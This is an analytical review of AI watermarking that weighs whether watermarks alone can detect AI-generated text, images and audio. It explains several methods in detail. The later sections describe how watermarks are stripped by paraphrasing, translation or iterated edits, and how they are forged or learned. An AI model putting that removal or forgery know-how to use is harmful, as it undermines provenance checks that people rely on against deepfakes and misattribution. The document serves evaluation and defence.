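# Hugging Face's "AI Watermarking 101" and whether watermarking alone can detect AI-generated content

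## What the Hugging Face post says and what is attributed to it

Watermarking AI-generated content means placing a pattern in a text, picture or recording so that people or software can later recognise it as the output of an AI system. *AI Watermarking 101*, published on Hugging Face's blog on 26 February 2024, is an introductory survey of the methods. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where developers share AI models, datasets and small web applications called Spaces. The post credits nine authors, including Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite, Derek Thomas, Emily Witko, Ezi Ozoani, Josef Fukano, Brigitte Tousignant and Margaret Mitchell. People cite it for the claim that watermarking cannot by itself solve the detection of AI-generated content, but the post does not contain that sentence and mostly recommends watermarking.

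The authors wrote "AI Watermarking 101" with deepfakes in mind. Fake images of Taylor Swift, videos of Tom Hanks and recordings of Joe Biden, then US president, had all made the news in the preceding months. The authors say people were using such material to sell products, manipulate pictures of people without their consent, phish for private information and mislead voters. It spreads quickly on social media and does much of its damage before any correction arrives. Deepfakes are a hard test for watermarking because, in nearly all of these uses, the person making the fake has something to hide and so has a reason to avoid or remove a watermark.

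Hugging Face also writes about watermarking from an unusual position, because it hosts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone downloads a model, Hugging Face cannot control whether the model's output carries a watermark. A company such as OpenAI, by contrast, can watermark everything its image generator makes, because the generator runs on its own servers.

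### Terms and tools

In *Digital watermark*, a review for the French data protection authority, Léautier (2023) warned that "watermarking" can refer to several different practices in AI. The claim about detection is hard to test without distinguishing between them.

From here on, "watermark" means a pattern in the content itself, such as a bias in word choice or a slight change to the pixels or sound. The term refers to invisible watermarks unless "visible" is specified. A detector is software that looks for one particular watermark, usually with a secret key.

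Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin that travels with the file. The usual format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signature lets anyone check that the record hasn't been altered, but it doesn't keep the record attached to the image, so a screenshot won't include it. The European Union's 2026 code of practice on AI-generated content also distinguishes digitally signed metadata from imperceptible watermarks, with a separate measure for each. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, C2PA is the only technology that fits the metadata measure.

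A classifier uses style or artefacts, such as badly drawn hands, rather than a watermark to guess whether content is AI-made. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking research, treats this approach as a losing one because these superficial flaws have largely disappeared as models have improved.

Watermark detectors and classifiers can both produce false positives, where human-made content is reported as AI-made, and false negatives, where AI-made content goes unreported. A classifier makes both errors when it guesses wrong. Watermark detectors also produce false negatives when an AI-made picture has no watermark, and better detector engineering cannot fix this. Even when the detector works correctly, finding no watermark doesn't tell the user whether the picture is AI-made.

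Hugging Face uses "watermarking" more loosely, for any marking of content that conveys additional information, "such as authenticity". The post then draws two distinctions, the first between visible and invisible marks. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 image generator put a row of five coloured blocks in the bottom right corner of its pictures, which anyone could see and presumably crop out. The companies Imatag and Truepic embed invisible marks.

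The other distinction is when the mark is added. A developer can add it while the model is generating, which requires access to the model but tends to be more robust because the mark is part of the generation process. Or someone can add it afterwards, which works even on the output of a closed commercial model but may not suit every kind of content (the post's example is text). *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* later divided the first group into methods that leave the model unchanged and intervene as it generates, and methods that build the mark into the model's parameters. The difference is large for a platform that hosts open models, because a user who downloads a model can skip a separate marking step, while a mark in the parameters comes with the download and stays at least until someone retrains the model.

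On the Hub, Imatag watermarks images during generation, using modified versions of popular models such as Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. Truepic watermarks finished images and also attaches signed C2PA metadata. Imatag publishes the code that calls its watermarker but keeps the watermarker and detector private. Truepic keeps its watermarking code private but offers a public library for checking the signed metadata.

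Truepic also worked with Hugging Face and the watermarking company Steg.AI to build a Space that combines the two kinds of mark. Truepic's *Identifying AI-generated content from open source models* explains that the image gets signed metadata and an invisible watermark when the model generates it. If the metadata is later lost, the watermark links to a stored, signed version of the image. This is a practical way to address the main weakness of signed metadata, and it is based on the premise that one technique is not enough.

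Four other tools in the post protect images that people share. They don't mark what an AI system produces, so they have no bearing on detection. Glaze and Photoguard alter images imperceptibly so that AI systems process them badly, and Nightshade and Fawkes "poison" images so that models learn the wrong things from them. Readers can easily confuse protecting images with marking AI output. The A.I. Ethicist's *The Battle Against Deepfakes through AI Watermarking*, a newsletter summary from the weeks after the post was published, singled out Nightshade as a promising deterrent to deepfakes.

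### What the authors claim

"AI Watermarking 101" concludes in its last line that "AI watermarking is not foolproof, but can be a powerful tool" against malicious and misleading uses of AI. By itself, this is a mild endorsement, but four remarks in the body of the post support a stronger reading.

- In a pipeline with open code, removing the watermarking step is "trivial".
- The Imatag and Truepic detectors are each specific to their own method.
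- Nobody has yet proved that universal watermarking of text is possible, and the authors add that the same goes for images.
- Short texts give much lower confidence, because the usual method favours some words over others and a detector needs many words to notice the tilt.

"AI Watermarking 101" calls it "currently impossible" to tell whether a language model wrote a given text without access to that model. This claim is about detection without a watermark, so it counts against classifiers. If anything, it strengthens the case for watermarking text when it is generated.

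The word "alone" comes from the wider debate. Scientific American's *Tech Companies' New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn't Enough* reported that experts agreed a watermarking system alone would not be enough. It also quoted Florian Kerschbaum, a data security researcher at the University of Waterloo, who called watermarking one of the few technical options and said nobody could predict how reliable it would become. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* judged watermarking inadequate without other methods of detecting and sorting AI content.

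A version of the claim has since appeared in official guidance. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new code of practice means* (2026) reports the code's position that no single marking technique can meet the law's four requirements (effective, interoperable, robust and reliable) for content that might circulate online. In August 2026, after Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models' output, experts in Entrepreneur India's *Watermarking AI Content* (2026) welcomed the move but cautioned against making it the only benchmark.

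These sources use "alone" in different senses. The EU code addresses the weakness of a single mark by adding signed metadata to the watermark. The Council on Foreign Relations wants detection methods other than watermarking. Someone could accept the code's position but reject the stronger claim, believing that a good enough combination of marks would be enough to detect AI-generated content.

### The argument in five premises

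Put together from the post and the debate around it, the case runs as follows.

1. A watermark can disappear, through ordinary editing or deliberate removal.
2. People can forge a watermark, so that content appears to come from a model that did not produce it.
3. Much AI-made content never carries a watermark.
4. A detector reads only the watermark its makers designed it for.
5. The origin of a piece of content does not settle whether it is true.

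Therefore, watermarking alone cannot reliably tell people which content is AI-made, or which content to believe.

The post supports Premise 4 more firmly than the other premises, stating it outright for the two image detectors. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* extends the point to AI developers in general, saying that each can build a detector only for its own watermark, and concludes that they will have to coordinate.

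The post makes a narrow version of Premise 1. It describes two ways to defeat a watermark on purpose. If the watermarking code is open, an attacker can read it to find edits that disable the watermark. An attacker with access to a detector can keep editing a synthetic item until the detector's confidence drops. The post also notes that people can edit metadata. It says little about accidental loss, or about removal by someone who has neither the code nor a detector. Text can easily lose its watermark in either way. TDWI's *What Is AI Watermarking* (2026) observes that translating a passage into another language and back typically destroys the watermark. EFF, the digital rights group, points out that a second, weaker AI system with no watermark of its own could reword the text.

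"AI Watermarking 101" contains about half of premise 3. Its remark on open pipelines explains how a model released with a watermark can produce unmarked content, since the user only has to remove the watermarking step. The post doesn't mention the simpler case of a developer who never added a watermark. Brookings lists open-source models among the complications and sets the modest goal of making evasion harder, so that most AI content, chiefly from popular models, remains identifiable. It expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

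The post does not include Premise 2, which is a little surprising because the evidence was already public. In a 2023 interview with Mitchell, one of the post's authors, VentureBeat reported that a team working with Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had removed watermarks from AI images and added them to human-made ones, producing false positives. The post mentions the harm to people accused of faking genuine material but does not connect it to forged watermarks.

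The post also omits Premise 5, and its definition leans toward the opposite view by listing authenticity as something a mark can convey. The case for the premise comes from statements like interface's *Position Statement*, a European think tank's submission on the EU rules, which calls disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust. Mitchell's own demonstration page, Hugging Face's *Watermarking with Gradio*, suggests visible marks for disclosing AI content and invisible ones for marking content as authentic, then adds "And vice versa!" This supports the premise because whoever places a mark chooses its message, and finding one does not show whether the pictured event took place.

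The premises also differ in how strongly they support the conclusion. If the claim is about all AI-made content, premise 3 is enough on its own, since no watermark detector can find a mark that nobody placed. Premises 1 and 2 concern marked content and describe causes of false negatives and false positives, respectively. Premise 4 is mostly a coordination problem, which a shared service running many detectors would reduce. Premise 5 is not about detection, because it would hold even if every detector were perfect. It is relevant only if the goal is to protect people from deception, as it was for the authors, but in that case it is important.

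### Why the authors favour watermarking anyway

In the VentureBeat interview, Mitchell granted that watermarks may not stop bad actors, but she called them a "really big deal" for people who want something like a nutrition label on AI content. She was interested in provenance, a traceable lineage of where content came from and how it changed, which helps with consent, credit and compensation and also shows what has gone into a model. She argued that watermarking is the right tool for the vast majority of users, because only some users are bad actors and only some of those have the skill to disturb a watermark.

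Counting the share of users who cheat works for Mitchell's purpose but less well for detection. A few capable people can make a fake that millions see, so that share is a poor guide to the harm. Removing a watermark also doesn't always take skill. TDWI gives the example of a student who runs AI-written homework through a paraphrasing tool and has probably defeated the watermark without knowing how watermarks work. Mitchell's assumption that removal takes skill fits images better, where TDWI considers watermarking techniques more mature.

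Hugging Face took the same position in *Introducing SynthID Text*, a later post with Google DeepMind that presented a text watermark from DeepMind's SynthID family. The post stated that the watermark was not designed to stop motivated adversaries directly, but that it could make misuse harder and could be combined with other approaches.

Hugging Face published *Visible Watermarking with Gradio* on 15 September 2025. The post introduced a single setting in Gradio, the company's library for building web application interfaces, that puts a visible mark on generated images and video. The mark can also be a QR code that links to more information. For chatbots, the same setting adds a line of attribution whenever a user copies the text. On her Hugging Face page, Mitchell presented the feature as an easy step toward helping people know what is real.

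That oversells it somewhat. A visible mark tells people that the marked item is synthetic but not whether unmarked items are, and anyone can delete a line of attribution from pasted text. Still, adding a mark takes almost no effort for a developer who wants to be open about using AI, and Hugging Face has relied on persuasion to get such marks adopted. In *Watermark?*, a discussion on the Hub, a staff member posting as clem suggested to the developer of a hosted demo that a watermark could be useful. A colleague pointed to the Gradio setting, and the developer added a watermark.

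## How watermarks are placed and read in text, images and audio

A program can slightly change millions of pixels in an image without anyone noticing. Text can't be changed this way because every bit of it is perceptible, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). A text watermark therefore has to be in the choice of words, and the main methods add it while the model is writing.

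### Green and red lists

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more of them. At each step, the model gives every token a score, called a logit, based on the text so far. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with the new token included.

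The text method in "AI Watermarking 101" comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It adds a few operations between the scoring and the draw:

1. The software puts the preceding token through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. An operator who wants to keep detection private mixes in a secret key.
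2. That number determines a shuffle of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software favours the green tokens and draws the next token.

The lists change at every step, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". Readers notice nothing odd because no word is always green.

The hard version of the method forbids red tokens. The resulting watermark is easy to detect, but the writing is bad. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the model can't write it if it is red. The soft version instead adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the logit of every green token. The bonus often determines which token appears when many have similar scores, but it changes almost nothing when one is far ahead, so "Obama" still follows "Barack" whatever its colour.

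The detector doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the lists from the text itself, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without knowledge of the lists will use about γT green tokens, so the numerator is the surplus of green tokens over that number. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the green count varies by chance in a text of that length.

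Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens. The expected number in unmarked text is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance. A 20-token text with 13 green tokens has the same 65% share, but the expected number is 10 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so z ≈ 1.3. Roughly one in ten unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

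Detection fails on short texts because the surplus of green-list tokens grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. If 65% of its tokens are green, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach z = 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. They put the false positive rate at that threshold at about 3 in 100,000.

A larger bonus lets text reach the detection threshold in fewer tokens. In the researchers' experiment with OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, 200-token texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold. Most of the misses were highly predictable passages, often text the model had memorised. When the researchers set aside the most predictable quarter of the 500 texts, the detector identified all the rest.

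These odds assume that each token is an independent trial, but repeated phrases violate that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name forty times contains forty green tokens from one chance result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues correct for this by counting each repeated pair only once.

Hugging Face describes the green and red lists correctly but misstates what the detector computes. The post says detection calculates the probability that the text comes from the model in question, but the z-test gives the probability that *unmarked* text would score so high. If a university checks 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. With a threshold of z = 4, the university would expect about three. The operator can make false positives from chance very rare by raising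 the threshold, but the detector will then miss more short watermarked texts.

### SynthID-Text and Claude's watermark

The soft green list changes the model's probabilities so that green words appear more often. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), can keep the probabilities unchanged and change only the source of randomness.

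Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares text watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, and the game is no different. But someone who knew the digits could look at the list of moves afterwards and work out where they came from.

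In SynthID-Text, a secret key and the last few tokens (four in the paper's experiments) play the part of pi. They settle each word through a small knockout tournament. With three rounds, it runs as follows:

1. The software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. A likely word can appear several times.
2. The key and the recent tokens give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
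3. The candidates meet in random pairs. The higher score goes through, and chance settles ties.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Every candidate comes from the model's distribution, so the tournament can't produce a word the model would never have used. With two candidates per match, averaging over all possible seeds gives exactly the original distribution, because the scores are as likely to favour one word as another. To detect the watermark, software with the key recomputes each word's scores and averages them across the text. The average is about a half for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text.

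Dathathri and colleagues tested how watermarking affected the quality of responses in Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random fraction of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared user ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality.

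Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a coarse measure, and Google was testing its own product. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used three automatic measures instead and found that, of six watermarks, SynthID-Text and one other "distortion-free" method changed the output of base models the most. They note that the distortion-free guarantee covers the next token on average, not the statistics of a finite set of texts. For a chatbot, I still expect users' ratings to matter more, since few people will notice a shift in word statistics that leaves the answers equally useful.

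Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for the watermark without the key or the undisclosed settings, and the planned test was inconclusive.

### How much choice the model has

Besides length, the main limit on a text watermark is entropy, which "AI Watermarking 101" leaves out. Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", so the key can decide between them without making the text worse for the reader. But only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", and the answer to "2 + 2 =" is nearly always "4", so neither offers a choice that could carry the watermark.

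Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta give a formula for this in *TextSeal* (2026). It applies to a close relative of SynthID-Text that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed. Unmarked text of T tokens scores T on average, while watermarked text scores at least

T + (π²/6 − 1)H

where H is the total entropy of the text and the number in brackets is about 0.64. With no entropy, the two averages can be the same.

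In a 200-token text where every token is a choice between two equally likely words, each token contributes 0.69 to H, so the watermark adds at least 89 points to the score. Chance typically moves the score of an unmarked text of this length by about 14 points, so the watermark is obvious. If only one token in twenty offers such a choice in a text of the same length, the watermark adds about 5 points, too few to distinguish from chance.

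Much of code has to be exact, which leaves less room for a watermark. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, although comments and other arbitrary choices can still hold some. Proofreading leaves even less room. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of someone's essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them to detect it. A translation by Claude does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word, even if the ideas are all someone else's. The watermark is therefore evidence about who chose the words, and a teacher or editor who wants to know who did the thinking needs other evidence.

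Operators can also change how varied a model's word choices are, for instance through its "temperature", which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model draws each word. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes such settings from their defaults.

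Better models may make the problem worse. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy. Developers can design the detector to make up for some of the lost signal. TextSeal, for example, gives more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice, but tokens where it had no choice carry no signal to recover.

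### Images

Images and audio have much more entropy than text, as Susser and colleagues note, so they can hold stronger watermarks. Google's system for images, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image*, works very differently from SynthID-Text. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes a finished picture, and a second, the decoder, checks whether a picture contains those changes.

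The encoder and decoder networks are trained together. The encoder marks an image, and the software then crops, compresses or recolours it, as people do online. The decoder has to tell marked images from unmarked ones after these changes. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes while limiting how much the encoder visibly alters the picture. This process produces the watermark pattern, so nobody has to design it by hand. A separate part of the watermark, the payload, carries a short string of bits that can, for example, identify the model that made the picture.

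Google chose to add the watermark after generation so that one decoder could cover all its image models, present and future. "AI Watermarking 101" suggests that marking during generation can be more robust, but marking afterwards needn't be fragile. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%:

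| Condition | SynthID-O | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 100% | 100% |
| 30 kinds of alteration, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| The same alterations at their most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |

All seven rivals also add their marks after generation, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. Google was also evaluating its own system, and it tested everyday editing rather than deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Within those limits, the result is very strong and far better than anything available for a short text.

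A false positive rate of 0.1% is still high for a service used across the internet. A service that checked a billion unmarked images at that rate would wrongly flag a million of them, so a large deployment needs a stricter threshold or the option of answering "uncertain".

Some pictures also have less room for a watermark. Gowal and colleagues, who developed SynthID-Image, had trouble with logos in a few flat colours, pixel art, sparse drawings and slow gradients, where small changes are easier to see or the watermark is easier to lose. They also accept that watermarking alone is not enough, writing that SynthID-Image "alone will not solve many of the problems" it was meant to address, including misinformation and impersonation.

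### Audio

AudioSeal, the main audio tool in "AI Watermarking 101", works in a similar way. A generator adds a faint signal to speech, a detector looks for it, and the developers train the two together. The detector gives a separate result for each sample of the recording (each 16,000th of a second), so it can find a marked stretch inside a longer recording. This is useful against a common kind of fake, in which someone splices a few synthetic words into a genuine speech. A single result for the whole file could miss those words or wrongly flag the rest of the speech as synthetic.

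The post's general account of audio is less reliable. It says that audio watermarks usually sit at frequencies people can't hear, below about 20 Hz or above about 20,000 Hz. AudioSeal can't use the upper range because a digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, which is 8,000 Hz at AudioSeal's 16,000 samples a second. AudioSeal's watermark has to share the audible range with the speech and be too faint to notice there.

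A watermark above 20,000 Hz would also be of little use in the post's example of a bank that recognises its customers' voices by phone. Traditional phone lines carry only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, so they would remove the watermark.

The post lists two other methods under audio watermarking, WaveFuzz and VenoMave. Judging by the titles of the papers that introduced them, both are data-poisoning techniques, which would put them in the same category as Nightshade rather than AudioSeal.

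### Uneven results across languages

Dathathri and colleagues reported that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages. The 2026 audit by Nemecek and colleagues supports this for base models, which simply continue a text, but not for instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots. The team generated texts of 100 to 200 tokens in eleven languages with three open-weight models and set the detector for 1% false positives. SynthID-Text's detection rates were as follows:

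| Model | Base version, average | Instruction-tuned, average | Instruction-tuned, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 100% | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 60.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 94.1% | 79.2% |

The other five watermarks generally did worse on the tuned models. These models are small, and Claude or Gemini may behave differently. But a detector that misses more than half the AI-written texts in one language is a poor basis for a general claim about detection.

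It isn't clear why tuning has this effect. Nemecek and colleagues blame higher entropy in the tuned models' output and say the drop mostly reflects where the threshold is set. Neither explanation fits SynthID-Text well, because higher entropy should strengthen a watermark, and giving each language its own threshold moved SynthID-Text's averages by less than one percentage point. Dathathri and colleagues observed that tuning can reduce entropy, which seems the likelier reason. The two sets of texts also came from different kinds of prompt, so tuning may not be the whole cause.

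For other watermarks, the threshold does matter. A method called Unigram caught none of the watermarked texts from the base version of Gemma when all languages shared one threshold, but caught 80% when each language had its own. *MirrorMark* (2026), which presents another text watermark, reports a milder version of the same problem. Its watermark was detectable in English, Chinese and Russian, but a threshold set on English didn't transfer cleanly to Chinese.

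No single language had the worst results throughout the audit. The gaps between languages tended to follow language families more closely than chance would explain, although six of the eight families had only one language each. A company therefore can't assume that its watermark's test results in English hold for other languages, or that results from one model hold for another.

Uneven marking can also hurt people who write in English. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) discusses research on students who used AI only for the editing their rules allowed. Essays by non-native speakers had stronger watermarks because the AI changed more of their words. A detector would flag these students more often, even though they followed the same rules as everyone else.

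Most standard tests would miss differences in watermark detection between languages or groups of people. Of the seven watermark benchmarks that the team reviewed across text, images, video and audio, only AudioMarkBench reported results by language or population group. It covered 25 languages and found that, after some alterations to the audio, detectors mistook unmarked speech for watermarked speech more often when the speaker was female than when the speaker was male. The team found no published work on whether detection in images varies with the people or visual traditions shown.

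## Whether watermarks survive editing and can be forged

Most of the detection rates so far come from unaltered content. Once content circulates, people can destroy a watermark by accident, for instance by translating a passage or compressing a picture. They can also remove it on purpose, or forge one so that a detector attributes content to a model that did not produce it in that form. Forgery is worse than loss in one respect, because a forged watermark appears to prove a false attribution.

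### Text

In *Watermark under Fire* (2024), Liang, Wang and colleagues compared ten text watermarks under twelve kinds of alteration. They updated the tests in 2025. The table shows, for three of the ten watermarks, the share of watermarked texts that the detector still found at a false positive rate of 1%. The texts were conclusions to academic papers, written by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

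| Change to the text | SynthID-Text | Kirchenbauer's green list | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 91.9% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Paraphrase (heavier of two levels) | 49.8% | 48.5% | 87.7% |
| Translation into French and back | 23.2% | 22.2% | 92.1% |
| Diluted to a tenth of a longer human text | 3.9% | 0% | 85.7% |

SynthID-Text and the green list score each token using the tokens just before it, so changing a word also spoils the evidence in the words just after it. Unigram uses one fixed green list for every token, so a changed word affects only itself, but a fixed list should be easier for an outsider to learn.

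Unigram's good result also depends on which model does the rewording. The paraphrases in the table came from Dipper, a specialised paraphrasing model. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report that when ChatGPT reworded the texts once, detection fell below 30% for every method in the study. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a new way to check text watermarks, repeated the test with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that none of the watermarks compared stayed reliably detectable.

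Tamim and Khan tested the same three watermarks on 30 texts each. Before any changes, the detectors found only nine of the green-list texts, five of the Unigram texts and six of the SynthID-Text ones. They then missed almost every paraphrase of the texts they had found: all 100 for the green list, all 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text.

The low detection rates before editing partly reflect strict settings. The two green-list methods flagged a text only if its score reached z = 4, and SynthID-Text rated every text it missed as "uncertain". The 100 green-list rewordings came from just nine original texts, and the SynthID-Text software was an open-source version that may behave differently from Google's system. These results are therefore weak evidence about how often a commercial detector would miss an unedited text, but they agree with the larger studies on paraphrasing.

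*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight text watermarks and found that common user behaviour can substantially weaken them, even when users aren't trying to evade detection. A student disguising an essay and a researcher translating her own AI-assisted summary may change the text in the same way, and the detector can't distinguish the two cases.

### Images and audio

Image watermarks survive everyday editing far better. Google's strong results for SynthID-O came from its own tests, but an outside test of Meta's Pixel Seal watermark also produced strong results. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) put the watermark on 500 generated images and made three altered versions of each, using compression, a 10% crop and a simulated screenshot. Their checking system classified all 3,500 test images correctly,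 including the 1,500 altered ones, so it must have found the watermark in every altered image.

In 2023 Soheil Feizi's group at Maryland tried to remove watermarks deliberately and said it had broken every one it tested. That claim covered the methods of the time, and the attacks had conditions. One worked on watermarks that changed images only slightly, while a more general one needed either access to the detector's inner workings or a large collection of marked and unmarked images.

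In later work, image watermarks remain vulnerable to capable attackers. Nemecek and colleagues cite a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, where the winning system removed a variety of watermarks and kept the images looking good. They also cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. Attackers have less to practise on when a commercial watermark is secret than when it is published, which probably helps, but it would be unwise to count on it staying secret.

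Hugging Face describes AudioSeal, a watermark for audio, as robust to many types of editing, but that doesn't establish how well it would withstand deliberate removal. Detectors can also report a watermark in audio that has none, as the false positives in AudioMarkBench show.

### Whether an unremovable watermark is possible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known theoretical argument against watermarking. It defines a watermark as "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. The paper measures quality with a function Q(x, y), which scores output y from 0 to 1 as a response to prompt x.

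Their theorem says that, given a prompt x and a watermarked output y, an efficient attacker can find another output y′ that very probably has no watermark and for which Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the provider uses. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge quality, at least up to the level of the model's own outputs.
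- The attacker can make random small changes that often preserve quality and that, after enough repetitions, lead to a good output more or less unrelated to the starting point.

The theorem follows because a detector with few false positives can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt. Someone who can move freely among good answers will therefore almost certainly reach one the detector doesn't flag.

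The new output only has to be as good as the old one, and its meaning can change. A student can submit a different essay that would get the same grade. But someone who wants to pass off a particular fake photograph of a politician needs that picture, so the theorem is a less direct threat to the use of watermarks to detect such fakes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack. It lowered the green-list watermark's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, with only a slight loss of quality according to GPT-4. They removed two image watermarks as well.

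*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on three text watermarks and found that neither held well. In 4,555 tests, AI models matched every altered text to its original, even after up to 1,000 small edits or about 100 rewrites of the whole document, so the texts had not moved as far from their originals as assumed. The best automatic judge of quality was only 77% accurate against human judgments. Attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but the rate fell to about 10% after human checks excluded texts that had lost quality.

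These results refute the idea that removal is easy for any attacker with any tool, but they are less reassuring than the 10% suggests. That figure averages several kinds of attack, from swapping single words to rewriting whole documents, and a real attacker would choose the one that worked best. A text can also lose its watermark while still resembling its original closely enough to trace. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved. The GPT-5.6 Luna result is at least consistent with that. For text, ordinary paraphrasing by a good model is now a bigger practical problem than the theorem.

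### Why a durable watermark is easier to misuse

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an expert study for the European Commission, explains that a watermark that survives editing can be misused, because someone can change what a text says and leave the provider's watermark in place. A watermark that breaks when the text changes is hard to misuse in this way but very easy to lose.

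A small edit can change the meaning of a text with a green-list watermark and leave the watermark easy to detect. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text has 160 green tokens, which gives a z of about 8.5. Adding the word "not" to a sentence of medical advice could reverse its meaning, yet z would stay above 8 even in the worst case. The detector would still be right that nearly all the words came from the model, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model gave the altered advice.

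Outsiders can also learn a watermark and put it on text the provider's model never wrote. Puccetti cites research in which attackers did this using only a model's outputs, and Tamim and Khan cite a 2025 forgery attack that covered SynthID-Text. Even without an attacker, a model trained on watermarked text may pick up the watermark and reproduce it, in which case a positive result points to the wrong model.

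Puccetti rated five ways of identifying AI-generated text on scales from 1 (worst) to 5. The ratings are one expert's judgments based on the literature, not measurements.

| Method | Survives editing | Hard for outsiders to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during generation | 3 | 4 |
| Watermark built into the model's parameters | 3 | 3 |
| Signed metadata | 1 | 5 |
| Provider's searchable log of its outputs | 4 | 4 |
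| Classifier | 3 | 3 |

A log of generated content can still identify content after editing and is hard to forge, but the provider has to keep a copy of everything its users generate, and only the provider can search it.

Signed metadata and watermarks have opposite strengths, and Puccetti recommends combining them for general-purpose text generators. Even with both, someone can strip the metadata, alter the text and leave the watermark. The missing metadata would be suspicious if readers knew it had been there, but metadata disappears whenever anyone copies and pastes a paragraph, so its absence is normal.

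Intact metadata can also mislead, because the C2PA standard allows a signer to leave out the fact that AI made the picture, and the signature is still valid. Nemecek and colleagues produced images whose valid metadata described a human edit while the watermark identified them as AI-generated. Each check passed when run separately. Comparing the two results exposed every contradiction, which is a good reason for platforms to run both checks together, but the comparison would not help if someone had first removed the watermark. The team also signed the images with a certificate it had made itself, so a tool that accepts only recognised signers might have rejected the signature anyway.

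A better design may eventually ease the trade-off. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, found no existing image scheme that survives editing, resists forgery and lets anyone check it. They designed one that would:

1. Software computes a fingerprint of the image, a short description that ordinary edits barely change.
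2. The provider signs the fingerprint with a private key.
3. A durable watermark hides the fingerprint and signature in the image.
4. Anyone can later extract them, check the signature with a public key and compare the hidden fingerprint with a fresh one from the picture.

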